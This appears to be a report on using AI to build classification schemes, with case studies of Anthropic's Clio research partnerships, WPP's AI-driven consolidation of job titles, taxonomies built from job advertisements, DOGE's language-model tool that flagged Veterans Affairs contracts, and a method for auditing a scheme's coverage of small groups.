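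The groups first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the categories with the original chats. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which is less casual. Anthropic withheld all results from one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the question's bad wording had distorted them.

One cause of such errors is requiring an answer for every conversation, even when the question doesn't apply. If asked about users' attitudes to running, Claude might infer that someone who wants a book recommendation prefers to sit still. Anthropic recommends adding a residual category such as "n/a". Without one, asking what went wrong in each conversation will produce a reported problem for every one.

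Anthropic has published the three groups' aggregate results. Its agreements with the groups let it review their work only for privacy, accuracy, its own confidential information and anything that would help people break its rules, so it could not block findings merely because they were inconvenient. Other researchers can now check the groups' conclusions against the published categories, but if they think a different question would have produced better categories, they still need Anthropic to run it.

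## Job titles regrouped with AI: WPP and taxonomies built from job advertisements

Grainger (2026) reports in *AI is rewriting the rules of job titles* that WPP, a British advertising group, used AI to consolidate its 55,000 job titles into 600 "role archetypes", standard roles that each stand for many similar jobs. The archetypes cover 85% of WPP's roughly 100,000 people. On these figures, the average title covered fewer than two people, while the average archetype covers about 140.

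WPP probably has many of these titles because for decades it was a loose federation of agencies with their own identities. One of its personnel chiefs said WPP was "the parent company you went to for approvals" (Birchall, 2026, *WPP’s sweeping restructure could save £500 million*).

### What WPP did

The closest thing to a first-hand account is an interview with Josh Newman, WPP's head of people strategy, by the personnel consultant Josh Bersin. According to Bersin's summary, *How WPP, The World’s Leading Ad Agency, Is Transforming Itself With AI*, WPP's board wanted to improve productivity. WPP used its own AI and software from the vendor Reejig to find out what everyone was doing, then simplified its roles to prepare for WPP Open, its AI platform. Bersin adds that the project helped people find new jobs and advance their careers, but he gives no numbers.

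WPP was therefore looking at jobs in terms of productivity. Its own AI chief, Daniel Hulme, warned in Mi3's *'An entirely fluid workforce'* that optimising a workforce for a single metric could badly backfire.

Most of the published figures come from Bersin, and they vary. The original number of titles is 55,000 in Grainger's article, 60,000 in the interview summary and 65,000 in the Josh Bersin Company's *Reejig Launches Work Architecture Platform To Speed Transition to AI* (2025). BriefGlance's *The End of the Job Description* (2026), which promotes Reejig, mentions a workforce of 84,000 and capacity gains of "up to 25%". The 25% could come from a single team, and spare capacity can mean either more work or fewer people.

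Grainger writes that the project mapped what staff "actually did day to day", but it is unclear how. According to the Josh Bersin Company's *Job Redesign Around AI* (2025), Reejig built its library of tasks by scanning job advertisements and matching them to job descriptions. The software can also read a company's own documents. If WPP relied mainly on advertisements and descriptions, the archetypes reflect what employers say the jobs involve. The Josh Bersin Company defends the method because, it says, work in each business area is "amazingly similar" across companies. But software that fills in tasks from other companies' advertisements will make jobs look more alike than they are.

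WPP does not appear to have published the archetypes, the rules for placing people in them, or a list of the jobs left out. The interview has a segment on validating the new roles, but Bersin does not say in his summary who validated them or whether staff could object. Nobody appears to have publicly linked the archetypes to any decision about pay, promotion or redundancy.

WPP has cut jobs. Birchall reports that its headcount fell from 108,044 in 2024 to 98,655 at the end of 2025, and dpa-AFX's *WPP Reportedly Plans Up To 1,000 More Job Cuts* (2026) reports that up to 1,000 more cuts are expected by the end of 2026. But WPP had also lost major clients, including Coca-Cola's North American business, so the timing is not evidence that the archetypes led to the cuts. Cassidy's *AI won’t transform your business—until you redesign work itself* (2026) reports that Laura Weis, WPP's head of human-AI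 strategy, advises companies to redesign roles rather than eliminate them, but this general advice does not commit WPP to doing so.

### The 15,000 people outside the archetypes

If the archetypes cover 85% of about 100,000 people, about 15,000 fall outside them. The number depends on the date of the headcount. Reejig's figure of 84,000 is 85% of the headcount at the end of 2025, which leaves 14,655 people. But the Josh Bersin Company had already reported the consolidation in June 2025, and subtracting 84,000 from the 2024 headcount would leave about 24,000.

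WPP may also still have far more than 600 titles. If the 15,000 people kept their old titles, at the old average of 1.8 people per title, they would have more than 8,000 titles.

Freelancers may not be in either group, because staff records often omit them. Freelance Informer, a trade site, links WPP's cuts in freelance work to its use of AI agents, so a count of employees could exclude some of the people most affected.

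It is hard to say whether the new scheme harms or helps people. Suppose a "brand storyteller" earns £40,000 and a "content strategist" earns £48,000. If they do the same work, the two titles hide unequal pay, and a shared archetype would expose it. If the strategist also deals with clients' emergencies at weekends, the titles record a real difference, and a shared archetype would hide the weekend work. To judge the WPP scheme, a reader would need to know:

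- Who the 15,000 are. They might be rare specialists, senior managers, or the entire staff of an agency that WPP has not yet reviewed.
- What an archetype decides. Staff have more to lose if it sets their pay or determines whom managers compare them with in a round of redundancies than if it only suggests training courses.
- How much pay varies within each archetype, and whether WPP has raised the lowest salaries.
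- Whether WPP kept the old titles in its records, so that somebody can later check which differences the merger removed.
- How an employee can challenge a placement.

A specialist whose job falls outside the archetypes may find it easier to negotiate her own salary, but she may also have no obvious next job in the company.

### The case for fewer titles

The best argument for consolidating job titles is that it makes pay comparable. Workplace Journal's *WPP gender pay gap narrows as more women reach top roles* (2026) reports that women's mean pay at WPP in the UK was 20.3% below men's in 2025. The official page for *WPP 2005 LIMITED*, one of the group's companies, shows that women made up 36.7% of the highest-paid quarter and 55.0% of the lowest-paid. Ogilvy (2026), a WPP agency, points out that a pay gap is not the same as unequal pay for equal work, since the gap could arise entirely because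 men hold more of the senior jobs. To find out whether it does, WPP has to decide which jobs count as equal, and it can hardly compare men and women within titles that have fewer than two people each. Mercer, a consultancy, also cites the European Union's Pay Transparency Directive as a reason for companies to reorganize their job categories.

Shared roles can also help people move within a company, because an employee at one agency can see that a vacancy at another is for the job she already does. Workday, which sells personnel software, describes a similar project at Plexus, which cut its job profiles from 5,800 to 1,000. Some common jobs had 40 or 50 versions, and the duplication frustrated employees. Plexus first asked 100 business leaders for their views. This is more consultation than WPP has made public, though managers may not know what their staff would object to.

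Standard roles also make it harder for managers to inflate titles by giving someone a grander one instead of a raise or new duties. Aaron Olman, a consultant whom Grainger interviewed, warns of the opposite, "title deflation", in which staff lose status on paper. Someone who loses the word "director" from her title may be unaffected at WPP but at a disadvantage when she applies for a job elsewhere.

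A company can get most of these benefits without discarding detail. Rework reports that in June 2026 the consultancy Deloitte made its titles more specific, for example by changing "Senior Consultant" to "Senior Consultant, Functional Transformation", and recorded seniority separately. WPP could similarly keep specialist titles under its archetypes and use the archetypes to compare pay.

### CLIMB: occupations from job advertisements

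Reejig's method is proprietary, but researchers have published comparable ones. Li, Kang and De Bie (2025), in *Building Data-Driven Occupation Taxonomies*, introduced CLIMB, the method that Nakashima and colleagues later tried on software research. It turns job advertisements into a taxonomy of occupations in four steps:

1. A language model marks which passages in a sample of advertisements describe the job itself. A smaller program learns from these examples and removes everything else, such as descriptions of company culture.
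2. A language model playing a personnel expert reads pairs of advertisements and decides whether a job seeker would consider them the same occupation. Another small program learns from its answers (about 40,000 pairs for the American data), and a formula uses that program's scores to group all the advertisements.
3. A language model names and describes each group. CLIMB then merges near-duplicates, such as "Software Engineer" and "Software Developer", and deletes any group that spans two occupations, such as "Accountant + Bookkeeper".
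4. One agent proposes broader categories and another checks them. They repeat this level by level until fewer than ten categories remain at the top.

The checking agent is a fixed set of rules. It makes sure that every category has exactly one parent, that the first agent has not invented any categories, and that the number of parents is within a set range. It does not check whether a category belongs under its parent, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that illogical groupings can get through.

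They also call the process "objective" because it does not need a starting list from experts. But the second step defines sameness from a job seeker's point of view, which is a value choice. Two cleaning jobs may look the same to an applicant, while a safety inspector would separate them because one involves dangerous chemicals. The third step favours large employers, where accounting and bookkeeping are more likely to be separate jobs. The taxonomy has no category for someone who does both, as one person may in a small firm.

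Li and colleagues tested CLIMB on job advertisements from Palestine, Botswana and the United States. They built each taxonomy from nine tenths of the advertisements, and three language models then sorted the rest. The table compares CLIMB with TnT-LLM and with ESCO, the European Union's expert-made classification. Agreement between the three models is scored from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect).

| Advertisements | Scheme | Finest categories | Agreement | Coverage |
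|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palestine | CLIMB | 91 | 0.73 | 98.5% |
| | TnT-LLM | 87 | 0.59 | 89.3% |
| | ESCO | 1,760 | 0.46 | 95.3% |
| Botswana | CLIMB | 277 | 0.63 | 97.8% |
| | TnT-LLM | 200 | 0.42 | 81.2% |
| | ESCO | 1,760 | 0.56 | 98.8% |
| United States | CLIMB | 671 | 0.54 | 97.3% |
| | TnT-LLM | 130 | 0.62 | 79.5% |
| | ESCO | 1,760 | 0.46 | 97.2% |

CLIMB's agreement is lower than TnT-LLM's on the American data mostly because its categories are finer. At a broader level with 190 categories, its agreement rises to 0.67.

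The comparison with ESCO is less fair. Li and colleagues call ESCO's structure "bloated" because the models used only about 5% of its categories for the Palestinian advertisements. But the test had only 271 advertisements, so even if each had gone into a different category, they would have filled only about 15% of ESCO's 1,760. An official classification also needs categories for occupations that employers rarely advertise.

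No human experts checked the results, so the agreement may not extend to people who do these jobs. The same caveat applies to the model annotators Nakashima and colleagues used.

### What advertisements leave out

CLIMB's taxonomies reflect local economies. The taxonomy for Botswana includes safari guides and several kinds of diamond work. In the Palestinian taxonomy, humanitarian and community work is one of six top-level categories and includes specialists in water and sanitation.

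However, the Palestinian advertisements all came from one website. Aid organizations tend to recruit through written advertisements, while a family workshop or a farm is more likely to hire a cousin or a neighbour. The taxonomy therefore probably overstates how much of the region's work is humanitarian. Unpaid work, such as caring for a parent, is missing because nobody advertises it.

The number of advertisements also reflects vacancies rather than workers. Suppose two occupations each employ 1,000 people, but workers stay an average of one year in the first and ten years in the second. If employers advertise every replacement, the first produces about 1,000 advertisements a year and the second about 100. A method that needs a minimum number of examples will find the high-turnover occupation more easily.

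Even for jobs that employers do advertise, the advertisement describes what they want before anyone has started. Employers may ask for a degree that the work does not require, and the advertisement cannot include what the new employee learns or takes on later. Interviews like TaskNet's can reveal that kind of work.

But advertisements are very good evidence of employers' demand. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, values them because they are numerous and detailed enough to show demand for "Python programming" rather than for computing in general. They can also reveal new occupations early. *Noise is Signal* (2026) treats advertisements that fit no existing group as possible signs of a new one. It found 118 such advertisements for prompt engineers and 87 for AI safety researchers. Neither occupation had an O*NET code in June 2026.

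### An open taxonomy of AI skills

Meisenbacher and Norlander (2026), in *Building a Custom Taxonomy of AI Skills and Tasks*, used job advertisements to find out which AI skills employers want. They searched 32 million American advertisements from 2024 and 2025 for 590 keywords from earlier lists and found 5.58 million matching sentences. They kept only the 251,000 sentences from advertisements with at least three matches.

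Some filter was necessary because "torch" is the name of both a machine-learning library and a welder's tool. But this one also removes an advertisement for an office manager if it mentions AI tools only once. The taxonomy therefore favours people who build AI or work with it constantly over those who use it occasionally in another job. This matters because Meisenbacher and Norlander hope such taxonomies will guide careers and training programmes.

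A formula and a language model then built the taxonomy much as they do in Clio, but sentences that fit no group went into a residual category called "noise". Meisenbacher and Norlander compared leaving these sentences out with moving each one to the nearest group. They also tried adding similar sentences from other advertisements, and keeping only the sentences closest in meaning to the keywords.

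They tested each version on 10,000 advertisements they had set aside. Two language models marked which sentences described an AI skill, and the researchers measured how well each taxonomy picked out the same sentences. The best version, which used only the quarter of sentences closest to the keywords and added none, scored 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. No version with added sentences scored above 0.56. Leaving out the noise made little difference; the best score was then 0.66.

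Meisenbacher and Norlander conclude that "less is more", though they caution that this depends on the purpose. The evidence that adding sentences hurts is strong, but the benefits of stricter filtering fell just short of statistical significance. The test also counts sentences, and an advertisement for a machine-learning engineer has many more about AI than one for an office manager. A taxonomy could therefore score well while missing most people who use AI only occasionally.

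Other people can change these choices because Meisenbacher and Norlander published their code, keywords and taxonomies. They also repeated the study on 1.5 million US government advertisements that anyone can download. A college that trains office staff could lower the threshold from three matches to one and rebuild the taxonomy from the public advertisements. An employee who disagrees with WPP's archetypes has no published list or rules to work from.

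## Veterans Affairs contracts: "direct patient care" as the test of what could be cut

In March 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer, wrote a program that used a language model to decide which contracts the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) could do without. It labelled these contracts "munchable". The VA runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics for former members of the armed forces. Lavingia worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group that Elon Musk then led. Unlike WPP, Lavingia published his rules, so outsiders can check what they favoured.

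### Thirty days for 90,000 contracts

The cuts began before Lavingia arrived. Fahrenthold, Nehamas and Singer-Vine describe in *Facing painful cuts, the VA reported dubious savings to DOGE* how DOGE staff picked out more than 870 contracts, looking especially for "consulting" and "research". On 25 February the VA's secretary, Doug Collins, announced nearly $2 billion in cancellations. Within two hours a senior health official had identified more than 100 cuts that could damage clinical trials, cancer care or suicide prevention, and the VA halted the terminations the next morning. In early March it settled on 585 cancellations, which the department's *VA to terminate 585 non mission critical or duplicative contracts* calls the first step in an audit of roughly 90,000 contracts worth more than $67 billion.

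President Trump had ordered agencies to review their contracts and grants within 30 days. ProPublica, a non-profit news organization that obtained the code and the contracts it flagged, reports that Lavingia started on 17 March and finished a first version the next day, using AI to help write the code. He had no experience of health care or government. He said nobody could review 90,000 contracts by hand in the time allowed. At an hour per contract, the review would have taken about 500 people working full time for 30 days. The VA had nearly 500,000 employees, so this was possible in principle, but few of them knew contracts and most had other work.

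### Levels, lists and undefined words

Lavingia's program sent each contract to the model twice, first to extract details such as the vendor and value, and then to decide whether the contract was munchable. Both times it sent only the first 10,000 characters, because Lavingia had to use an older model that the VA already had under contract. ProPublica equates that with about 2,500 words, though in ordinary English it is probably closer to 1,700. The model therefore received only the opening pages, which contain little more than a summary.

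Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reprints the instructions alongside ProPublica's analysis. Lavingia ranked contracts by their distance from patients:

| Level | Description | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Direct patient care, such as a bedside nurse | Not munchable |
| 1 | Necessary consultants whose work VA staff could not take over | Not munchable |
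| 2 and above | "Multiple layers removed from veterans care" | Munchable |

He added lists that protected eight kinds of direct care, including giving medicines, supplying wheelchairs and maintaining "critical" medical equipment, and 17 kinds of audit and inspection. He also listed work without that protection, which included 23 "soft services" or consulting-type services, such as data management, and ten tasks that VA staff could supposedly take over easily, such as call centres and basic IT support.

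Lavingia wrote the categories, but the model had to interpret them. He did not define a "layer", a "necessary" consultant or the diversity programmes he wanted to cut. He told the model to distinguish medical from psychosocial support but, as the public policy professor Shobita Parthasarathy pointed out, he did not say which to keep.

Lavingia protected the maintenance of critical medical equipment but listed "healthcare technology management", the hospital trade's name for that kind of work, as a soft service. He also listed "Case abstracts, casefinding, follow-up services" as soft. These are the main tasks of a cancer registry, which records patients' tumours, treatment and survival, though they could sound like paperwork to an outsider. ProPublica reports that hospital staff warned about cancelled registry contracts, and that DOGE had marked one such contract "for immediate termination".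 It is unclear whether Lavingia's program had any part in that.

Lavingia and other DOGE staff revised the instructions after looking at earlier results. Lavingia guessed that a colleague had complained that the program was "not being aggressive enough". ProPublica found that all the corrections marked as responses to past errors concerned contracts the program had not flagged for cutting. Someone presumably also worried about cutting too much, since the list of protected audits is long. But if people check the results only for contracts the program should have flagged, each revision will make the list of cuts longer.

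### An internet connection and a billing service

Several of the flagged contracts supplied VA offices with internet service. Lavingia had told the model to spare healthcare IT infrastructure "directly supporting patient care" but to cut basic IT support, so his instructions could justify either keeping or cutting these contracts. The model described one connection as "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care" and added that VA staff could probably do the work themselves.

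The second reason is weak, because a hospital system can run its own network but normally buys its connection to the outside world from a telecommunications company. The first reason is harder to call a mistake. Lavingia had asked how far a service was from care, not whether care could continue without it, and a cable is several steps from a patient. A doctor who cannot open a patient's records would place the connection much closer to care, but the model applied the test as Lavingia wrote it.

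The other contract concerned the accuracy of medical records and billing. Lavingia's exceptions included "medical billing and coding compliance audits", so if the contract was for audits of this kind, the model should not have flagged it. It described the services as "essential to ensuring accurate medical records and billing" but still flagged them as an administrative "soft service". According to ProPublica, it did the same with many other audit and compliance contracts.

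This looks like an assignment error, because the scheme had a rule for the case, but the ranking probably contributed to it. Nearly all of the model's justifications contained some form of the phrase "direct patient care", and auditors don't provide that care. Given dozens of detailed instructions, the model seems to have defaulted to the broadest one.

The label may have made matters worse, because "soft" suggests that other people could manage without the work, while "support" leaves open how much they depend on it. Other work now looked dispensable by comparison with nursing, which had itself once been invisible in hospital accounts because hospitals included it in the price of a room.

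### Amounts misread as $34 million

The most obvious mistakes were in the amounts. The model listed about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000, for an implausible total of about $37 billion, more than half the value of all the VA's contracts. Lavingia said that VA staff later corrected these errors. Like an assignment error, a wrong amount can be checked against a correct answer, which in this case was in a public database.

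Another contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients. The lifts are "critical safety devices for employees and patients", according to the contract. The model entered "not found" in every field for the contract's details, but still labelled it munchable, assuming it was for "administrative or related support services".

Either a better reading of the document or a different set of labels would have prevented this. Lavingia reserved "N/A" for modifications to existing contracts, so the model had no category for contracts it could not judge, and a lack of information counted as a reason to cancel. Anthropic had a similar problem when Clio had to answer questions that did not apply.

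### Distance from the core task

Data alone can't show whether closeness to direct patient care is the right test. The table compares this test with another possible one for four kinds of VA contract. Fahrenthold and colleagues mention the chaplain and the air-conditioning work, but nothing suggests that Lavingia's program flagged either.

| Contract | Distance from the patient | If nobody did the work |
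|---|---|---|
| Chaplain in Denver | At the bedside | Dying patients might go without last rites |
| Ceiling lift maintenance | One step away, through the staff who use the lifts | A lift could fail while holding a patient |
| Cleaning air-conditioning equipment in Long Beach | Further away | Airborne illnesses could spread through the hospital |
| Hospital internet service | Several steps away | Staff could lose access to online records at once |

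Ranking by closeness to patients puts the chaplain first and the internet service last. Ranking by how soon a cut would physically harm patients would nearly reverse the order. Lavingia's version of the closeness test was narrower. His examples of direct care were mostly examinations, procedures and medication, so the chaplain might have ranked low on both tests.

Brandon Roberts, a ProPublica reporter, says in GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* that the underlying assumption was that anyone who is "not like a bedside nurse" is not directly involved in care. That is slightly unfair to Lavingia, who also protected the supply of medicines and equipment. But Roberts is right that the model had no way to determine what the people on most contracts were doing.

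Ranking contracts by their distance from patient care is a sensible precaution when time is short. A mistake about a nurse's contract hurts patients directly, whereas a hospital can run for months without an updated product catalogue. The rule is also easy to explain to veterans. However, distance is a poor guide to waste, since a hospital can overpay for nurses too. Contracts far from patient care can also be necessary. One VA contract pays $8,200 a year for a fence that keeps drunk people out of the New Orleans hospital during a Mardi Gras parade, and the contractor is probably right that somebody has to put it up.

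Lavingia did not invent the principle. *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026), a Bureaucracy Times blog post summarizing a report by the VA's inspector general, describes a questionnaire that the VA had drawn up for its review. The questions were whether a contract provided direct care to veterans, required skills the VA could not hire, or was merely administrative support such as scheduling. The Department of Homeland Security used a similar ranking, sorting more than 17,000 contracts into "mission critical", "mission essential" and "other", according to MeriTalk. Managers looking for savings will probably start with "other" because it ranks lowest.

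### How many contracts ended

ProPublica counted more than 2,000 contracts that the program had flagged. Lavingia told Fahrenthold and colleagues that he had identified more than 4,000 potential cuts, which may include other runs or methods. By June 2025, ProPublica had found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts, though the VA had not released a complete list of its cancellations. One of these contracts was for maintaining a gene sequencer used in cancer research, and another helped measure and improve nursing care.

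Congress had trouble getting one too. In a letter published by the Senate Veterans’ Affairs Committee (2025), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the inspector general to investigate the cancellations, including any use of AI. The committee's Democratic members published their own account in January, in the Senate Veterans’ Affairs Committee Democratic staff's *Breaking the PACT* (2026). The inspector general reported in September, and Mordowanec (2026), in *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year*, gives the main result. The counts are far apart:

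| Who counted | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| VA, March 2025 | Cancellations it announced | 585 |
| Committee staff, June 2025 | Terminations in federal databases from 20 January to 30 May | More than 650 |
| VA, July 2025 | Contracts it told Congress it had terminated or was terminating | 1,667 |
| Democratic staff, January 2026 | Cancellations, not counting another 14,000 contracts that expired | About 2,000 |
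| Inspector general, September 2026 | Terminations among 2,210 contract actions | 435 |

Some of the difference comes from reinstated contracts and from the choice of unit, since one contract can include many separate orders. But the VA had also applied the category "terminated" too broadly. According to Bureaucracy Times, the inspector general found that only 366 of the 1,667 contracts belonged in it, and the VA later reinstated 17 of those. Most of the rest were orders for things like prosthetics and wheelchair ramps that suppliers had finished delivering. One official told the inspector general that DOGE representatives "wanted to claim credit for any contracts that ended".

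The savings also shrank, from the $120.9 billion that the VA first reported to $1.1 billion, according to *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (Oliverio, 2026). The VA had valued one contract action at more than $21 billion when it was worth about $74 million. Bureaucracy Times attributes such figures to a faulty dashboard and to officials who did not know contracting terms, so errors this large did not require a language model. *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026), a government-wide report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that some of DOGE's published savings were wrong or lacked evidence, though its detailed sample did not include the VA.

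The number of contracts that ended because of Lavingia's program is still unknown. *Breaking the PACT* links all 2,000 cancellations it reports to a flawed AI model. That claim is too strong, because the VA had announced 585 cancellations two weeks before Lavingia started work. Bureaucracy Times mentions no finding by the inspector general about AI. Even the two dozen contracts that ProPublica identified might have ended for other reasons.

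### Human review of a sorted list

Lavingia told ProPublica that the VA terminated no contracts "without human review". He gave his list to VA employees and said of its order, "I basically put munchable at the top and then the others below." He said he would never recommend that anyone run his code and follow its output.

The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, told ProPublica that decisions rested on "careful and methodical multilevel reviews" by employees, including the career experts responsible for each contract. He said the cancellations would not harm veterans' care, and that the VA would have a contingency plan before canceling services to veterans or work it could not do itself. But many people inside the VA told ProPublica that the process was so opaque they could not see who made the final decisions.

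The most detailed evidence about the review comes from the weeks before Lavingia arrived. On 21 February, officials received 1,049 contract actions and had less than 11 hours to review them, clear them with senior managers and report back. One person would have had 38 seconds for each, and 20 people sharing the work would have had less than 13 minutes. Some offices did not finish, and a VA director told the inspector general that the VA's senior advisers and DOGE representatives ordered the terminations to go ahead anyway. An internal email from the same period limited staff to 255 characters when they defended a contract.

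Heckman (2026), in *VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews*, reports that the terminations still generally complied with the requirements, which mostly govern how to end a contract, such as giving written notice and settling what the government owes. The government may end a contract whenever it considers this to be in its interest, so compliance is not evidence that the contract was dispensable.

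By the time Lavingia produced his list, staff may have been reviewing more carefully, or may have stopped paying attention to DOGE. He told Fahrenthold and colleagues that power had shifted back to the VA and that nobody seemed to listen to him. His account would explain why so few of the flagged contracts are known to have ended, and it supports his claim that people made the decisions. But if staff ignored the list, the case is weak evidence of how well human review works.

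Reading the flagged contracts carefully was feasible. At an hour each, 2,000 contracts would take one person about a year, or 50 people about a week. But a reviewer who starts from a sorted list has to justify keeping any contract that is already flagged. She can save the internet contract by explaining what depends on it, but the next internet contract will get the same label. She also has little reason to look at the contracts that weren't flagged. If the VA was paying twice the going rate for nurses, that contract would be near the bottom of the list, where nobody had to defend it.

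### What a better model would change

Waldo Jaquith, who once oversaw IT contracting at the Treasury, called AI "absolutely the wrong tool for this". Cary Coglianese, a law professor who studies how governments use AI, doubted that off-the-shelf language models were reliable enough. They were judging models from early 2025 or before, and the one Lavingia used was already old by then. A current model could read each contract in full and look up its value in the public database. It would probably recognize the ceiling lifts and apply the exception for audits, and it might point out that some of the instructions contradict each other.

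The claim that VA staff could take over the work is harder to check. The model gave this reason for a third of the contracts it flagged. The contracts don't show whether the VA has people free to do the job, and at the time the VA had a hiring freeze and a plan to cut around 80,000 jobs. Lavingia acknowledged that the freeze prevented the VA from hiring replacements. Coglianese added that some of these services are cheaper to buy, and that bringing them in-house could take staff away from patients. A better model could account for all this only if someone gave it the staffing records and asked it to compare costs.

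A model that read the contracts better would still apply the same test. It could flag that closeness to the patient is a poor measure of what hospitals need, and the VA would then have to decide whether to rank contracts by something else, such as how soon patients would come to harm without them. If the VA kept Lavingia's instructions, a more capable model would apply them more consistently. It would still place the internet service several layers from a patient. Because cancer registry work is on the list of soft services, the model would label it "munchable" every time, including any registry contracts that the older model had spared by accident.

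## Reviewing a proposed scheme before it is adopted

Staff at Veterans Affairs reviewed contracts that a program had already labelled, but hospital staff appear to have had no say in the labels. Reviewing the scheme itself can change more, if it happens before budgets and software depend on the categories.

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to sort 1,000 requests that its facilities team received over three months. The team's manager chooses to sort them by type of fault. The agent returns four categories: heating (300 requests), furniture (220), doors and locks (200), and plumbing (180). It labels the other 100 "none".

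All 100 requests that fit no category come from the night cleaners. They report that the lights go out at ten while they are still working, that the supply room locks itself at eight, and that the alarm comes on before they have finished. The building is working as programmed, so these requests don't belong in a list of faults. The scheme covers 90% of requests, which would pass the 85% bar in agentic clustering.

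### List the decisions that will depend on it

The reviewer should start by asking what people will do with the totals. If the totals only help technicians look up old requests, the missing category hardly affects the cleaners, but if they determine next year's maintenance budget, the cleaners may work in the dark for another year. It helps to identify who will make each decision and ask her what she would do if heating had the highest total.

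This step fails when new uses appear later, as happened when codes meant for disease statistics came to be used for hospital billing. A year from now, someone at the company might use the totals to find out which shift complains most. Nobody can list such uses in advance, but the company can require a new review for any new use.

### Read the agent's record

A finished scheme shows only the categories that were kept. In agentic clustering, as described by Löwe and Silcock, each agent that proposes categories also lists the texts behind each one and the texts it could not place. When the investigating agent recommends a change, it records its searches, the texts it read and its reasoning. If one agent suggested a category for building hours and another rejected it because "nothing is faulty", a reviewer could find that exchange and reverse the decision.

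The confidence scores can mislead because the auditing agent scores only the texts it places in a category. The average could be 4.8 out of 5 even if every request from the cleaners went under "none". The agent also looks for extra texts when a category has few examples, but not when a group of people has few requests in any category.

The record contains only the options that some agent considered. If all the agents sorted by type of fault, it may not show any other approach. The record can also be very long. A reviewer with an hour should probably read the merges that involved a category only one agent had proposed, because rare kinds of work are likely to disappear in those merges.

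### Read what ended up under "none"

Reading the 100 leftover requests takes 50 minutes at half a minute each. The reviewer should check who sent them as well as what they are about. A reviewer who looked only at the topics would see a few complaints about lights, locks and alarms, and miss that these were everything the night cleaners asked for in three months.

This step fails if the agent has to put every request in a specific category. It would then probably file the locked supply room under doors and the lights under a broader heading such as "heating and electrical". The residual category would be empty, and nobody would notice that the cleaners' requests have a common cause. The reviewer should also read the requests that the agent placed with the least confidence.

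A category with a specific name can also act as a catch-all. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, asked 26 workers to sort risks from workplace AI agents using three schemes. Under one scheme, 52% of the answers went into a single category, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". The workers could choose "no good fit", but they found a category for more than 96% of the risks under every scheme, so the problem could not be seen from coverage alone.

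### Measure coverage by group

Coverage for a group is the number of its requests that fit a named category, divided by the number it sent.

| Group | Requests | In a named category | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office staff | 700 | 700 | 100% |
| Reception and security | 190 | 190 | 100% |
| Gardeners | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Night cleaners | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The overall figure is an average weighted by the number of requests each group sends, so a group that sends 10% of the requests can lower it by at most ten points, even if the scheme leaves that group out completely. Raising the threshold from 85% to 95% would catch the problem for the cleaners but not for a group half their size.

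Small groups are also easy to miss when a reviewer spot-checks the scheme. Suppose she reads 100 of the 1,000 requests, chosen at random. The chance that the first of the gardeners' ten requests is outside her sample is 900/1,000. If it is, the chance for the next one is 899/999, and so on. The chance of missing all ten is

900/1,000 × 899/999 × … × 891/991 ≈ 0.35

She would therefore see nothing from the gardeners about one time in three. On average, her sample would include only one of their requests, which is too few to judge from. She would do better to read all ten of their requests, along with about 30 from each larger group.

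Reading the requests matters because coverage does not measure how well each one fits its category. The gardeners' coverage is perfect, but the agent might have put their request for shade in the tool yard under "furniture", where someone who buys office chairs would see it.

The groups are a classification scheme too, and a poor choice can hide the problem. If the company had combined the cleaners with reception and security as "support staff", coverage for that group would be 190 of 290, or 66%. That is low enough to notice, but it does not show that one team has no coverage. A breakdown by sex or age might show even less. The reviewer should try several breakdowns, including shift, site and employer.

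She should also compare the number of requests with the number of people in each group. If 60 canteen workers sent no requests, they may have no problems, or they may have no company email account. Coverage can't be calculated for a group with no requests, so it can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

### Sort the requests again under other lenses

An agent can sort the same requests again under a rival scheme for a few tens of dollars. Each rival scheme should help answer a question that somebody in the company has.

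| Lens | Result | Where the cleaners' 100 requests go |
|---|---|---|
| By type of fault | Heating 300, furniture 220, doors and locks 200, plumbing 180, none 100 | None |
| By remedy | Repair 560, purchase 240, change of setting 200 | Half of "change of setting" |
| By shift | Day 870, night 130 | Most of "night" |

Sorting by remedy helps the manager as well as the cleaners, because it shows that the team could deal with a fifth of the requests by changing a timer or a thermostat, without buying or repairing anything. Sorting by type of fault still helps a manager decide whether to hire a plumber or a carpenter. The company could avoid choosing between the two by recording both the fault and the remedy for each request.

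If the same model drafts all the rival schemes, they may all overlook the same things. A manager who already knows what result she wants could also pick whichever scheme supports it. She would be less tempted to do this if she wrote down which perspectives she will try, and why, before seeing any totals. At least one perspective should come from outside management. Three or four are probably enough, since few people would read twenty schemes.

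### Compare the draft with other people's schemes

Other schemes can show what a draft leaves out. La Malfa and colleagues did this in August 2026 for the risks of AI agents at work. They used a language model to generate 8,356 scenarios of what could go wrong when agents help with, or take over, 2,078 tasks from O*NET. They added 222 real incidents and 11 failures from an experiment with live agents. They then matched these to an existing list of generative AI risks and created new categories for themes that did not fit. The resulting scheme has 15 categories and 44 subcategories.

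One paper compared its 15 categories with ten other schemes, recording whether each scheme covered a category fully, partly or not at all. Nine of the ten fully covered discrimination, and seven fully covered physical harm. Only two fully covered manipulation by agents. None fully covered strategic failures or operational failures, such as an agent halting a process, and eight did not mention operational failures at all.

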